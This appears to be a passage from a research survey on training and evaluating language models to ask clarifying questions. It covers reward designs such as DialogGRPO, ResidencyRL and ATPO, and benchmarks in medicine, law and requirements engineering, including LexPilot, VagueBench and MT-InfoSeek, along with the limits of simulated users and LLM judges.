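Zhou and colleagues trained one version of their model on scores for whole interviews. Each score combined the share of findings elicited with the accuracy of the diagnosis, minus a penalty for length. They trained another version on scores for single turns. A question scored 1 if it brought out a new finding and 0 otherwise, and a diagnosis scored higher if it was accurate and based on more findings.

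| | Before training | Scores for whole interviews | Scores for single turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings elicited | 15.7% | 55.4% | 46.2% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 38.8% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Average number of turns | 10.3 | 27.5 | 17.3 |

The version trained on scores for single turns elicited fewer findings but diagnosed more accurately in ten fewer turns. It also wrote a summary and a plan before each message, which might have helped. However, the two versions were about equally accurate before preference training (60.8% with the plans and 62.8% without), so most of the difference arose during that training. The amount of data may explain some of it, since scoring single turns produced about eight times as many training pairs.

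### How DialogGRPO compares rival questions

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang and colleagues developed DialogGRPO, which works out in advance where different questions would lead. It prepares and uses each practice request as follows:

1. The researchers split a complete request into separate facts and hide some of them.
2. A strong language model that can see the hidden facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers each one.
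3. Each answer that reveals something leads to a new point in a graph. A point represents the set of facts known so far, so two conversations that reach the same facts in a different order meet at the same point.
4. The graph grows from each new point until all the facts are known, another program judges that they are enough for a good answer, or the conversation reaches a length limit.
5. Every question gets a reward for the new facts it elicited, plus a value for what followed.
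6. The model being trained, which never sees the hidden facts, learns to prefer the questions that scored better than their rivals at the same point.

The reward for a question is

α × min(new facts, cap) + average of (coverage − λ × further questions),

where α is the credit for each new fact. The cap stops one question from earning too much by asking for everything at once. Coverage measures, from 0 to 1, how well the final answer matches the full set of facts, and λ is the penalty for each further question. The average is over several continuations sampled from the graph.

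Suppose the dismissed man has said only that he lost his job last week, and four candidate questions compete at that point. With invented settings of 0.1 for each new fact, a cap of two facts and a penalty of 0.05, the scores might be:

| Question | New facts | Immediate reward | Later value | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where did you work, and when did you receive the notice?" | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +1.59 |
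| "What would you like to happen now?" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| "How many people work there?" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| "When did you lose your job?" | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −1.03 |

The later value of the top question is the average score of its two continuations. Both end in an answer with a coverage of 0.90, one after one further question and the other after three, so they score 0.85 and 0.75, which average 0.80. The bottom question reveals nothing new and has no continuation, so its later value is the average for the other three questions, 0.70, minus a penalty of 0.05 for a wasted turn.

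A question's advantage is its total minus the group's average (0.79), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.13). During training, each question's weight grows exponentially with its advantage. At one plausible setting, the top question would get about 14 times the weight of the bottom one. Training doesn't need a simulated user at every step because the program has already built the graph.

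Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B and tested how often it asked before answering:

| | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best paths in the graph | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

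The instruction encouraged questions, but the model asked almost as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Training taught it to tell the two cases apart. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate of unnecessary questions to the comparison of rivals, but imitation alone kept the rate nearly as low. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the example conversations, which showed the model when to answer.

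The coverage of the final answers rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests and from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests. The model hardly ever asked anything on complete requests, so part of the gain must come from writing answers that address more of the user's points. Removing the later value from the reward lowered coverage by about 0.06, and removing the immediate reward made the model elicit fewer facts per question.

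DialogGRPO's reward does not depend on whether a fact is decisive. A question that revealed the man's job title and office floor would earn twice the immediate reward of one that revealed only that he worked in Germany. The practice requests also came from complete messages to a real assistant, so the model practised recovering facts that users had thought worth mentioning. This may not prepare it to ask about facts that users rarely think of.

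### ResidencyRL's reluctant patients

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated medical cases. Another language model played the patients, who varied in temperament and in how well they understood medical terms. The patients kept their replies short, gave their medical history only when asked directly, and answered only the first question if the doctor asked several at once.

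In 5,000 of the cases, the patient withheld an important fact unless the doctor asked about it specifically, and "Anything else I should know?" was not enough. One patient with swollen lips said she took "a blood pressure pill" but named it only if asked. Others had been to a country with malaria, or had an injured tendon and had taken an antibiotic that can cause such injuries. Each case file listed the likely diagnoses with and without the hidden fact. These facts are closer to decisive facts than those in DialogGRPO, because each one changes the diagnosis by design.

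Another 2,583 cases tested safety with difficult patients, including some who played down an emergency or resisted advice to go to hospital. The remaining cases, almost 50,000, were ordinary consultations.

After each interview, a language model scored the transcript and the documents that the trained model had written. The treatment plan counted for a third of the marks and the diagnosis for two-ninths. Questioning about medicines, past illness, lifestyle and exposures counted for one-ninth, and communication, documentation and style for one-ninth each. In the safety cases, the trained model lost three points for missing a red flag, which equalled the maximum score for an interview. It also lost points for continuing past 30 turns, because without a limit it went through symptoms exhaustively.

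This reward is given once, at the end, for the whole interview, like an outcome reward. But some of the marks are for the questions, so it does not fit neatly into either category. During training, the median interview length rose from about 18 turns to 23.

Liévin and colleagues compared the model before and after training on 200 new safety cases:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
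| Good list of diagnoses that included the right one | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |

Missed red flags fell by 31% in relative terms. The gain in diagnostic accuracy is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. On ordinary cases, accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. The researchers used the same automated scoring for training and for this test, and found that it was biased in favour of the trained model. Even with that advantage, the trained model failed to ask a critical question in more than 40% of safety cases.

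Clinicians' judgements are stronger evidence. They compared 97 pairs of interviews without knowing which model had conducted which, and preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of pairs, its information gathering in 90.7% and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%. Both models worked within the same expert-designed system, so the training added something that careful instructions had not. But the patients were still simulated, and a thorough interview may impress a clinician without changing what happens to the patient.

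An outside benchmark, CRAFT-MD, separates questioning from medical knowledge. When the model received the complete case and named the disease in its own words, accuracy was 81.3% before training and 84.5% after. When it had to question a simulated patient first, accuracy was 58.1% before and 62.8% after. Having to elicit the facts therefore lowered accuracy by 23.2 points before training and 21.7 points after. If training had mainly improved the questioning, that gap should have narrowed much more.

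### When a higher score means a worse interview

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied the effect of rewards in three artificial tasks: renewing a prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing a dose of a blood-thinning drug. The model could ask about one finding at a time, such as a symptom or test result, then had to choose an action. The reward was

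U − 0.03n,

where U is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition and n is the number of questions. Because the researchers had set all the probabilities and values themselves, they could calculate the ideal strategy exactly.

They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, either with this outcome reward alone or with an added process reward for each question, equal to λ times the fall in uncertainty about the patient's condition. They tested both versions on the original reward, so the process reward could raise a score only by improving the interviews. In the pain task, the averages were:

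| | Questions asked | Score, all 60 cases | Score, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
| Outcome reward only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| With process reward | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 |

The ideal strategy asks an average of about 3.9 questions. In one emergency, it asked four, ordered emergency treatment and scored 0.83. The most common response from the model trained on outcomes in the same case was to ask one question and admit the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17. Training still raised this model's average score because emergencies were rare and shorter interviews did well enough in the common cases.

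Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the last column gives examples of a danger but can't show how common it is. The 35 moderate-risk cases are better evidence. Murphy and Saenz let the model attempt each case 12 times and counted the cases in which at least one attempt came close to the ideal score. Averaged over three training runs each, the share was 38% with the outcome reward alone and 67% with the process reward.

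A likely reason for the short interviews is that every question lowers the model's score by 0.03, while asking it helps only if the model uses the answer well. A model that has not yet learned to use the answers can raise its score immediately by asking less, and may then never get enough practice to learn. The deduction alone is a less likely explanation, because the ideal strategy faces the same deduction and still asks roughly four questions.

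In the dosing task, the strength of the process reward largely determined how much the model asked:

| Strength of process reward (λ) | Average number of questions | Interviews with one question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome reward only) | 1.40 | 91% |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% |

The ideal here is about 2.8 questions, so the strongest setting led to over-asking, which includes continuing to ask after the answer is settled. At λ = 0.1, the model asked about the right number of questions but scored −0.036, slightly below the −0.012 it scored with the outcome reward alone. Even the ideal strategy gained little from asking in this task, and at this setting the model's extra questions did not lead to better doses.

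The process reward didn't always preserve careful questioning. For prescription renewals, the model asked 2.8 questions on average after training on examples of good interviews. Further training cut this to 1.3 with the outcome reward and 1.6 with the process reward. Both rewards raised the average score, but the score on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to below 0.05.

Murphy and Saenz also removed all the emergencies from a set of example interviews. A model trained on the rest never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no successful attempts to reward. When they kept 30% of the emergencies, the model sometimes chose the right treatment, but further training did not make it do so reliably. Developers need to include rare dangerous cases in the examples, since reinforcement learning may not make up for leaving them out.

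The process reward in these experiments increases whenever uncertainty falls, so it has the same weakness as expected information gain. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding a question by how likely it is to change the best action, which is much closer to the question's value of information.

ResidencyRL's interviews grew longer during training, while these grew shorter. The reward may explain the difference, since ResidencyRL rewarded thorough questioning and did not penalize the first 30 turns. It also started from a much more capable model. Liévin and colleagues did not train a version rewarded for diagnoses alone, so their results cannot show how much the reward for questioning mattered.

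### Getting more from the final answer

An outcome reward can still be used to credit individual questions if the model tries several continuations from the same point. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ATPO*, did this with medical exam questions, giving the facts to a simulated user. The reward was 3 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for asking. When the result was hard to predict, the method tried four different messages and followed each one. Otherwise it usually followed only one, to save computing time. The method used the results to train a second program to estimate how well a conversation would end, and a question earned credit if it raised that estimate.

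On one set of exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 57.9% correctly after basic GRPO and 64.1% after ATPO. A simpler method that always tried two continuations reached 61.8%, so branching accounted for most of the gain. The trained model performed about as well when a different language model played the user. Murphy and Saenz found that a process reward beat an outcome reward in the pain task, but for the outcome reward they used basic GRPO and penalized questions. ATPO's results suggest that better use of the final answer could narrow that gap.

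*ProMed* (2025) uses a process reward based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the facts could arrive. Suppose that knowing which drug a patient takes and when they started it settles the diagnosis, but neither fact helps alone. A reward for immediate improvement would give all the credit to whichever question came second, while Shapley values would split it equally between the two facts.

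A developer can also make the reward for a correct answer depend on the evidence behind it. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) multiply the credit for a diagnosis by

0.10 + 0.90√c,

where c is the share of the available specialist reports on scans and other images that the model obtained. A correct diagnosis earns 10% of the credit with no reports, about 74% with half of them and all of it with every report. Reports earn nothing if the diagnosis is wrong. This discourages lucky guesses, and a model can't earn points just by collecting evidence. But it treats every report as equally important, so it can still encourage the model to obtain reports that would not change the diagnosis.

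### From medicine to law and engineering

None of these studies tested a medically trained model on legal clients or software requirements. The closest evidence comes from tests within medicine and tests on general requests.

Liévin and colleagues tested ResidencyRL on 300 cancer cases, although it had not trained on any. It scored higher than the original model in 42.9% of them and lower in 18.6%. Oncologists who reviewed a sample found its questions more targeted but noted that it often asked several at once, which might overwhelm someone who has just learned they may have cancer.

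Interviewing skills do not always transfer this well, even within medicine. Zhou and colleagues tested DoctorAgent-RL, a model that other researchers had trained on informal online consultations, with simulated patients based on hospital notes. It diagnosed 35.6% of them correctly, slightly less than Qwen2.5-7B did without interview training. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because the hospital notes described symptoms in a more structured way than the consultations did.

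DialogGRPO's training partly carried over to other kinds of requests. The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous factual questions, up from 1.1%. Its success rate on a set of booking and enquiry tasks rose from 11.4% to 24.7%.

The habit of asking before answering, and perhaps the ability to judge when to stop, may therefore transfer between fields more easily than knowledge of what to ask. A model that has learned to ask about medicines has no basis for asking a dismissed worker when the notice arrived unless it has also learned that legal claims have deadlines. Large language models have been trained on a great deal of legal text, so it is plausible, though untested, that training in medicine would teach them to use what they learned from it to choose questions.

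Law also requires a skill that medical training may not teach. In *DLawBench*, Zhang and colleagues expect a lawyer to separate the client's feelings and beliefs from facts that the client can prove. A doctor can treat a patient's report of pain as evidence, but a client's certainty that they were unfairly dismissed proves very little. A good test would give *DLawBench*'s simulated clients to the same model before and after medical training, and to a version trained on law. If the medically trained version asked more questions but missed the same legal facts as the original model, only the habit of asking would have transferred to law.

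### Rewards where no outcome is available

Simulated medical cases come with a correct diagnosis, which developers can use as the basis for a reward when training a model to ask questions. In a real legal matter, the outcome may take years, and a good claim can fail for reasons unrelated to the interview, so developers need another basis for the reward.

In law, developers could base the reward on the elements of a claim. *MAP-Law* (2026) describes a system that maps the client's facts and the elements the law requires, and uses the map to decide whether to look for more evidence or stop. The system does not use the map for training, but the share of elements covered could serve as a reward. A simple percentage would be misleading because a claim with four of its five elements still fails. Developers would also need to check that the model had chosen the right claim, since it could otherwise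 earn the full reward for covering every element of the wrong one.

Rewarding a general assistant for the amount of information it gathers would encourage it to ask too many questions. *RPS* (2026), a method that uses reinforcement learning to choose prompts, includes instructions for lawyers to retrieve as much comprehensive information as possible, and warns that clients may deliberately conceal unfavourable facts. That goal may suit a lawyer preparing for a trial, but it would be a risky training reward for a general assistant.

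For requirements interviews, *ReqElicitGym* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for the share of hidden requirements it uncovers, for uncovering them in few turns, and for making good strategic choices, such as when to probe and when to finish. Jin and colleagues already use the first two measures to evaluate OntoAgent. Both measures require a list of the hidden requirements, which exists only for simulated clients.

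Engineering has another option, because a program can test a requirement. Suppose a simulated shop owner's website gets 2,000 visitors at its busiest time, but the owner mentions this only when asked. After the interview, a program could check whether a site that only just met the written specification would handle that many visitors. The reward would depend on whether the model had learned about the peak traffic, however many other requirements it had collected. Planning problems allow a similar check, as in the Ask2Decide benchmark.

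For general advice, developers could write cases in pairs. A man dismissed from his job would send the same message in both, but in one he worked in Ohio and in the other in Munich. A lawyer can say what the right advice is in each case without waiting for a court to rule. If the model were rewarded only for getting both cases right, it would have to ask where he worked instead of guessing. Developers could add a third version in which he mentions Munich in his first message, and penalize the model if it still asks.

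## Testing with hidden facts and simulated users

To test whether a model asks for decisive facts, researchers need cases in which they already know what is missing. Most of them get such cases in the same way:

1. They start with a complete case that has a known right answer, such as a court judgment, a patient's record or a detailed request.
2. They remove some of the facts and show the model the rest.
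3. A simulated user holds the removed facts and reveals each one only if the model asks about it.
4. The conversation ends when the model gives its answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
5. A program, often another language model, scores the decision to ask, the facts recovered, the turns used and the final answer.

### Computing the scores

Suppose the dismissed man writes only that his employer let him go without giving a reason, and asks what to do. The simulated user has four more facts: he worked in Munich, the written notice arrived twelve days ago, he supervised a warehouse, and his manager was called Weber. The first two determine the right advice. If the notice arrived in the past three weeks, he should file a claim before the deadline. If it arrived earlier, he needs to ask a lawyer at once whether a court would still accept a late claim.

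The model asks where he worked and what his job was, then tells him to file this week.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to ask | A decisive fact was missing, and the model asked | Correct |
| Hidden facts recovered | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Decisive facts recovered | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Facts per question | 2 facts ÷ 2 questions | 1.0 |
| Coverage of the answer | F1 score, explained below | 0.50 |
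| Sufficiency | Do the known facts leave only one right answer? | No |
| Accuracy | Was the advice right? | Yes |

Coverage compares the points behind the answer with all the facts of the case, including those in the first message. This answer rests on three points: the dismissal, Munich, and an assumption that the deadline has not passed. Two of the three are facts of the case, so precision is 2/3. The case has five facts in all, so recall is 2/5. The F1 score combines the two:

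F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

Accuracy alone would give this conversation full marks, although the model never found out when the notice arrived.

A test needs complete requests as well as incomplete ones, to show whether a model asks questions when it doesn't need to. Suppose a model asks a question on eight of ten incomplete requests and on four of ten complete ones. Its F1 score is 0.73 for recognizing incomplete requests and 0.67 for recognizing complete ones, and the average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.70. A model that always asked or never asked would score only 0.33.

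### Whether models ask at all

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, VagueBench, from requests people had sent to a commercial assistant. Of more than 100,000 requests, they kept the 4,930 that were clear and detailed enough to break into parts. Each request has two vague versions. In the first, only the goal is unclear: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The second also loses most of the details, leaving "Help me work on this article". This second version keeps an average of 19% of the original information.

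This benchmark produced the finding that models asked questions on fewer than 11% of underspecified requests. GPT-5.4 asked most often on the vaguest requests, at 10.8%, but on only 1.6% of those with an unclear goal. Two graduate students thought that at least 96% of the vague requests they checked called for a question. However, they could see the complete requests, which made missing details easier to notice. Their figure is therefore probably too high, though hardly by enough to explain the gap between them and the models.

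LexPilot, which comes from a different team, shows what models do instead of asking. Zhang and colleagues took the incomplete texts from their writing study and sent them to three models. Another model sorted the replies:

| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that information is missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives general advice for different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
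| Gives general advice that ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicts the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

Kimi K2.5 told the farmer with the missing cornstalks, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss." But he could lose if the document he had signed gave the cornstalks to his neighbour. Conditional answers, the second type of reply, may serve the user well, so the share of poor replies is about 60% to 68%, not over 90%.

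For its main benchmark, LexPilot rebuilt 432 Chinese civil judgments as conversations between a client and a lawyer. Each judgment has a complete version and an incomplete one with the same number of turns. Legal experts checked that the missing details prevented a firm conclusion. The models were told to ask a question when a crucial detail was missing and otherwise to predict the verdict.

Claude Opus 5 had the best macro-F1 of the ten models, at 0.72. It recognized 84% of the incomplete consultations but only 61% of the complete ones, so it asked for more information in about two out of five cases that needed none. Most of the other models also erred on the side of asking. With suitable instructions, models do ask, but they often can't tell when they should. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to premature verdicts and unnecessary questions, though the researchers consider premature verdicts much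 more dangerous. A benchmark could instead weight each error by its consequences.

### Which facts they recover, and when they stop

A free-form question can be hard to score, because someone has to decide whether "Tell me about the paperwork" asks for the date of a notice. Huang and colleagues avoid this in most of MT-InfoSeek by having the model choose from a fixed list of facts. The benchmark has 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Many have several possible answers depending on the hidden facts, so there are 9,006 tasks in total.

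In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing, but they were much worse at judging how many facts they needed. When two facts were needed, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked exactly the right set of facts in more than 40% of these problems, or in more than 20% when three were needed. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

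A poor first question did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which only the second question asked about a needed fact ended with sufficient information almost as often (within five percentage points) as those in which the first question did. Persistence mattered more, and many models stopped too soon. As the number of missing facts rose from one to three, the correlation between a model's average number of turns and its success rose from 0.19 to 0.66. The comparison included GPT-5 and several smaller models, so newer systems may well do better.

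Huang and colleagues also varied how many questions a model could ask in each turn. With the same total number of questions, models often recovered more of the information they needed when they spread the questions over several turns. This is evidence against asking everything in one message, at least when the answers affect each other. In simple mathematics problems, however, models limited to one question per turn often stopped early and guessed.

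In LexPilot, a model that was better at noticing missing information was also not necessarily better at asking for it. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialized in Chinese law, was better at spotting incomplete consultations than all five general-purpose open models. But when every model had to ask, LegalOne-8B produced a useful question in only 62% of consultations, a lower rate than most of those five. Claude Opus 5 reached 74%, with two attempts allowed and one useful question enough to pass. The three strongest models had the most trouble with disputes over amounts of money, perhaps because the relevant figures are scattered through the case.

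*ReqElicitGym* tests the same skill in requirements interviews. It has 101 website projects with 632 hidden requirements, and the simulated client never volunteers one. The best of seven models found 32% of the hidden requirements. Models were moderately good at finding out what the site should do and show, but almost never uncovered requirements about its visual style. OntoAgent's tree of questions helped to uncover these.

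Some benchmarks use rubrics instead of counting released facts. PLawBench scores a model's follow-up questions against a rubric, and DLawBench uses rubrics based on court decisions to grade both the facts a model elicits and its legal reasoning. A rubric can give credit for a sensible question even if the client has nothing to reveal.

### The same patient with a different manner

How much a model learns also depends on how the simulated user behaves. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's manner while keeping the facts the same. The health part has 200 cases with 5,423 patient facts. For each case, a language model plays an ordinary cooperative patient and five patients with particular traits. One of the five is private, in a hurry, unfamiliar with medical terms and unlikely to volunteer anything. Another is well informed, patient and forthcoming.

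Across 20 models, conversations with the forthcoming patient covered 7.1 percentage points more of the questions a doctor should raise, and revealed 15.9 points more of the patient's facts, than conversations with the other patient. The two patients differ in several traits, so it is unclear from this test which trait matters most.

In one conversation about eyesight, the private patient told GPT-6 Sol, "I'd like to focus on what I should do next." The model gave next steps and never learned about the patient's earlier, uncorrected long-sightedness. It obtained 27% of the facts. With the forthcoming patient, who volunteered the long-sightedness and later some measurements, it obtained 77%.

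Both conversations received full marks for meeting the patient's expressed needs. GPT-6 Sol averaged 98.5 out of 100 on that measure but 41.0 on covering the questions a doctor should raise. A model can keep its answers brief when asked and still ask one short question about past eye problems. A benchmark that measured only whether users got what they asked for would miss the difference, because a patient who doesn't know that an earlier eye problem is relevant won't ask to be questioned about it.

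Facts that a user volunteers are weak evidence of how well the model asks questions. A fairer score would count them separately from the facts that the model asked for.

### Right answers from too little information

A model can often guess the answer without asking any questions. In MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, a model can question a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice medical question. When Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model only the initial information and did not let it ask questions, it chose the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases, compared with 86–91% when it had the full case. Perfect questioning would therefore add only about 22 to 28 points to that model's score on this benchmark, and a model with more medical knowledge could outscore one that asks better questions.

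Guessing works because some answers are more common than others and because the remaining facts, or the answer options, give hints. A model that treats every dismissed worker as American will usually be right if most of the test cases are American. It will look like a good adviser in testing, even though its advice could cause a worker in Munich to miss the deadline for challenging his dismissal.

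Accuracy and sufficiency need separate scores because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model gathered enough information. If the model had enough information and answered correctly, both its questioning and its reasoning worked. If it answered correctly without enough information, it guessed. A wrong answer despite enough information means the model failed to use the facts. If the model lacked information and answered incorrectly, it should have asked more, though it might have reasoned badly even with the missing facts.

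Models fail in both ways on MT-InfoSeek. In the logic problems, they answered correctly when they received all the necessary facts, so their mistakes came from the questioning. Huang and colleagues also gave different models the same finished conversation from a game of Twenty Questions, and some identified the hidden object much more reliably than others. In the medical problems, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every fact it needed. With pelvic pain, for example, a doctor has to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination.

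LexPilot measures how much the questioning improves the final answer. Each model predicted whether the court would support, partly support or dismiss each claim. The score is 1 if the model always agrees with the court and 0 if it agrees no more often than chance. Confusing "support" with "dismiss" lowers the score most.

| | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, up to three rounds of questions | Complete |
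|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

On average across all ten models, predictions made after questioning scored 23.84% lower than predictions made from the complete consultation. Predictions made without any questions scored about 31% lower, so questioning closed only about a quarter of the gap.

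In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues prepared conversations in which the questions either recovered the missing facts or avoided them. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after the useful questions and 0.386 after the useless ones, which was lower than its score with no questions. The irrelevant answers may have distracted it, or the longer conversation may have made the case seem more complete than it was. A test that only checks whether a model asks questions would pass both kinds of conversation.

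An adviser can sometimes give good advice without enough facts to reach a diagnosis or a verdict, so a test of advice should check whether the known facts are enough to decide what to do.

### Simulated users who are too helpful

A simulated user can make questioning look easier than it is. If a simulated patient lists its medicines in reply to "How are you feeling?", the model gets credit for a question it never asked. LexPilot checked for this problem in 72 cases. When legal experts asked directly for a missing fact, the simulated client gave a correct and sufficient answer 94% of the time. When questions mentioned only the general legal topic, the client revealed facts it should have withheld in about 6% of cases. When the fact was removed from the client's instructions, 93% of its replies admitted that it did not know. This is a good check to run before using any simulated user.

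*ReqElicitGym* compares its simulated client with real people. The researchers replayed the interviewers' side of 33 recorded interviews to the simulated client. It revealed a requirement in 8% of the places where the person had not, and withheld one in 13% of the places where the person had revealed one. The match seems close, but the simulated client also received a label marking each question as relevant or not. Real clients have to judge relevance themselves, and often can't.

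VagueBench's simulated user has a similar advantage. Its instructions list every hidden detail, the subjects that should prompt the user to reveal it, and a ready-made reply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results with such a cooperative user are probably an upper limit. If a question doesn't match anything on the list, the user gives a reply such as "no particular preference". That is harmless in a conversation about restaurants, but in a medical test, a similar reply to a question about allergies could sound like a "no" when the case file doesn't mention them. Deng and colleagues avoid this in PersonaChatBench by treating unrecorded facts as unknown.

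A simulated user can also be made harder to interview. In one version of LexPilot, the client answers the first relevant question vaguely and gives the fact only if the model follows up. In another, the client first gives incomplete or mistaken information and corrects it in the next turn. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 with the vague client and to 0.450 with the mistaken one. Even these clients are easier to interview than many real people, because they always supply the right fact if the conversation lasts long enough. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, results with simulated users did not predict how real people would fare.

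### Judges that are also language models

A language model usually judges whether a question was good enough. LexPilot's judge agreed with legal experts on 89 of 100 such decisions. That is respectable, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than one percentage point apart on this task. Given how often the judge and the experts disagreed, the order of the two models is weak evidence that one is better.

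A question that the judge accepts may also fail to elicit the fact. The researchers examined 136 accepted questions, and the simulated client did not answer ten of them satisfactorily. Checking the transcript for the fact itself is safer than giving credit for a question that should have elicited it.

The judge may give higher scores to models like itself. In *PersonaChatBench*, GPT-6 Luna played most of the users, did most of the grading and was one of the 20 models tested. Deng and colleagues say they can't rule out that the judge in their travel tasks scored models from its own family higher. Repeating the scoring with a judge from another developer would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of judge. MT-InfoSeek's logic problems don't need a judge, because an ordinary program can check whether the known facts determine the answer.

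### Preferences in place of decisive facts

Removing a detail from a request doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. One VagueBench user types "Palo Alto Japanese food". The hidden details all describe what the user wants: a place near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a person, preferably with a private room. Suggesting several restaurants at different prices does no harm, and the user can easily add that they want a private room.

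The style requirements in *ReqElicitGym* are also preferences. A client who dislikes a page's colour will notice as soon as they see it, but the shop owner may not discover that the site is too small until the November sale. *ReqElicitGym* counts each as one hidden requirement.

This limits how well the scores measure a model's ability to elicit decisive facts. A model could do well on VagueBench by learning to ask about budget, format and occasion, without ever asking about medicines. A model that asks only when a fact could change its advice might score badly for not asking about preferences. LexPilot tests this ability more directly, because its experts checked each omission against the court's reasoning.

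Test designers can check whether a fact is decisive by replacing it with a plausible alternative and seeing whether an expert's advice changes. The warehouse supervisor's job title isn't decisive if the expert would give a driver the same advice, but the location is decisive if replacing Munich with Ohio changes the advice.

### A test with paired cases

Pairs of cases with the same opening message could help in training, and they would also avoid many of these weaknesses in a test. For example, the man who wants to delete all the photos on his phone could appear in two cases. In one, his mother looks at the synchronized photos on her tablet, so the advice is to keep the online copies. In the other, nobody else uses the photos and he has a separate backup, so the advice is to go ahead.

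MT-InfoSeek already uses groups of tasks that start with the same information and end with different answers. The same approach would suit ordinary advice if experts wrote or checked the cases in each group. As in training, each case also needs a version that includes all the relevant facts from the start, to catch models that ask unnecessary questions.

Suppose a test has 100 such pairs, and that a model always answers correctly once it knows the decisive fact. Different habits would produce these scores:

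| What the model does | Incomplete cases answered correctly | Pairs with both answers correct | Complete cases with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks and always assumes the same version | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Never asks and guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Asks for the fact half the time when it is missing, and otherwise assumes the same version | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Always asks for the fact, even when it is already there | 100% | 100% | 100% |
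| Asks for the fact only when it is missing | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If cases are scored in pairs, a model can't gain by assuming the more common one. This scoring could also encourage the model to ask about every remote possibility, so the decisive facts should be common or serious enough to justify a question. A third group of cases would leave out a fact that sounds important but doesn't affect the advice, such as how many photos the user has. The model should answer these immediately.

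For each conversation, the test would record whether the model obtained the decisive fact, how many questions it asked and whether its answer was right. It would first run every model on the complete cases. If a model can't give the right advice about synchronized photos when it has all the facts, its failure on the incomplete version is weak evidence about its questioning.

The opening messages should come from people who know the fact but not why it matters. A researcher who deletes a sentence from a message may remove something that users nearly always mention. LexPilot's law students and laypeople left out details even though they were trying to describe the case fully. A test designer could give volunteers a case like the man's, ask them to write to an assistant for help, and keep the messages that don't mention the mother's tablet.

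## What happened with real users

The Oxford trial of medical chatbots let ordinary people write their own messages. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for the trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, and gave each up to two invented cases to imagine as their own. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a next step, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right next step for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

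The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full text of a case, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users on the next step and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

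### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much of the gap arose before the model named a relevant condition and how much after.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
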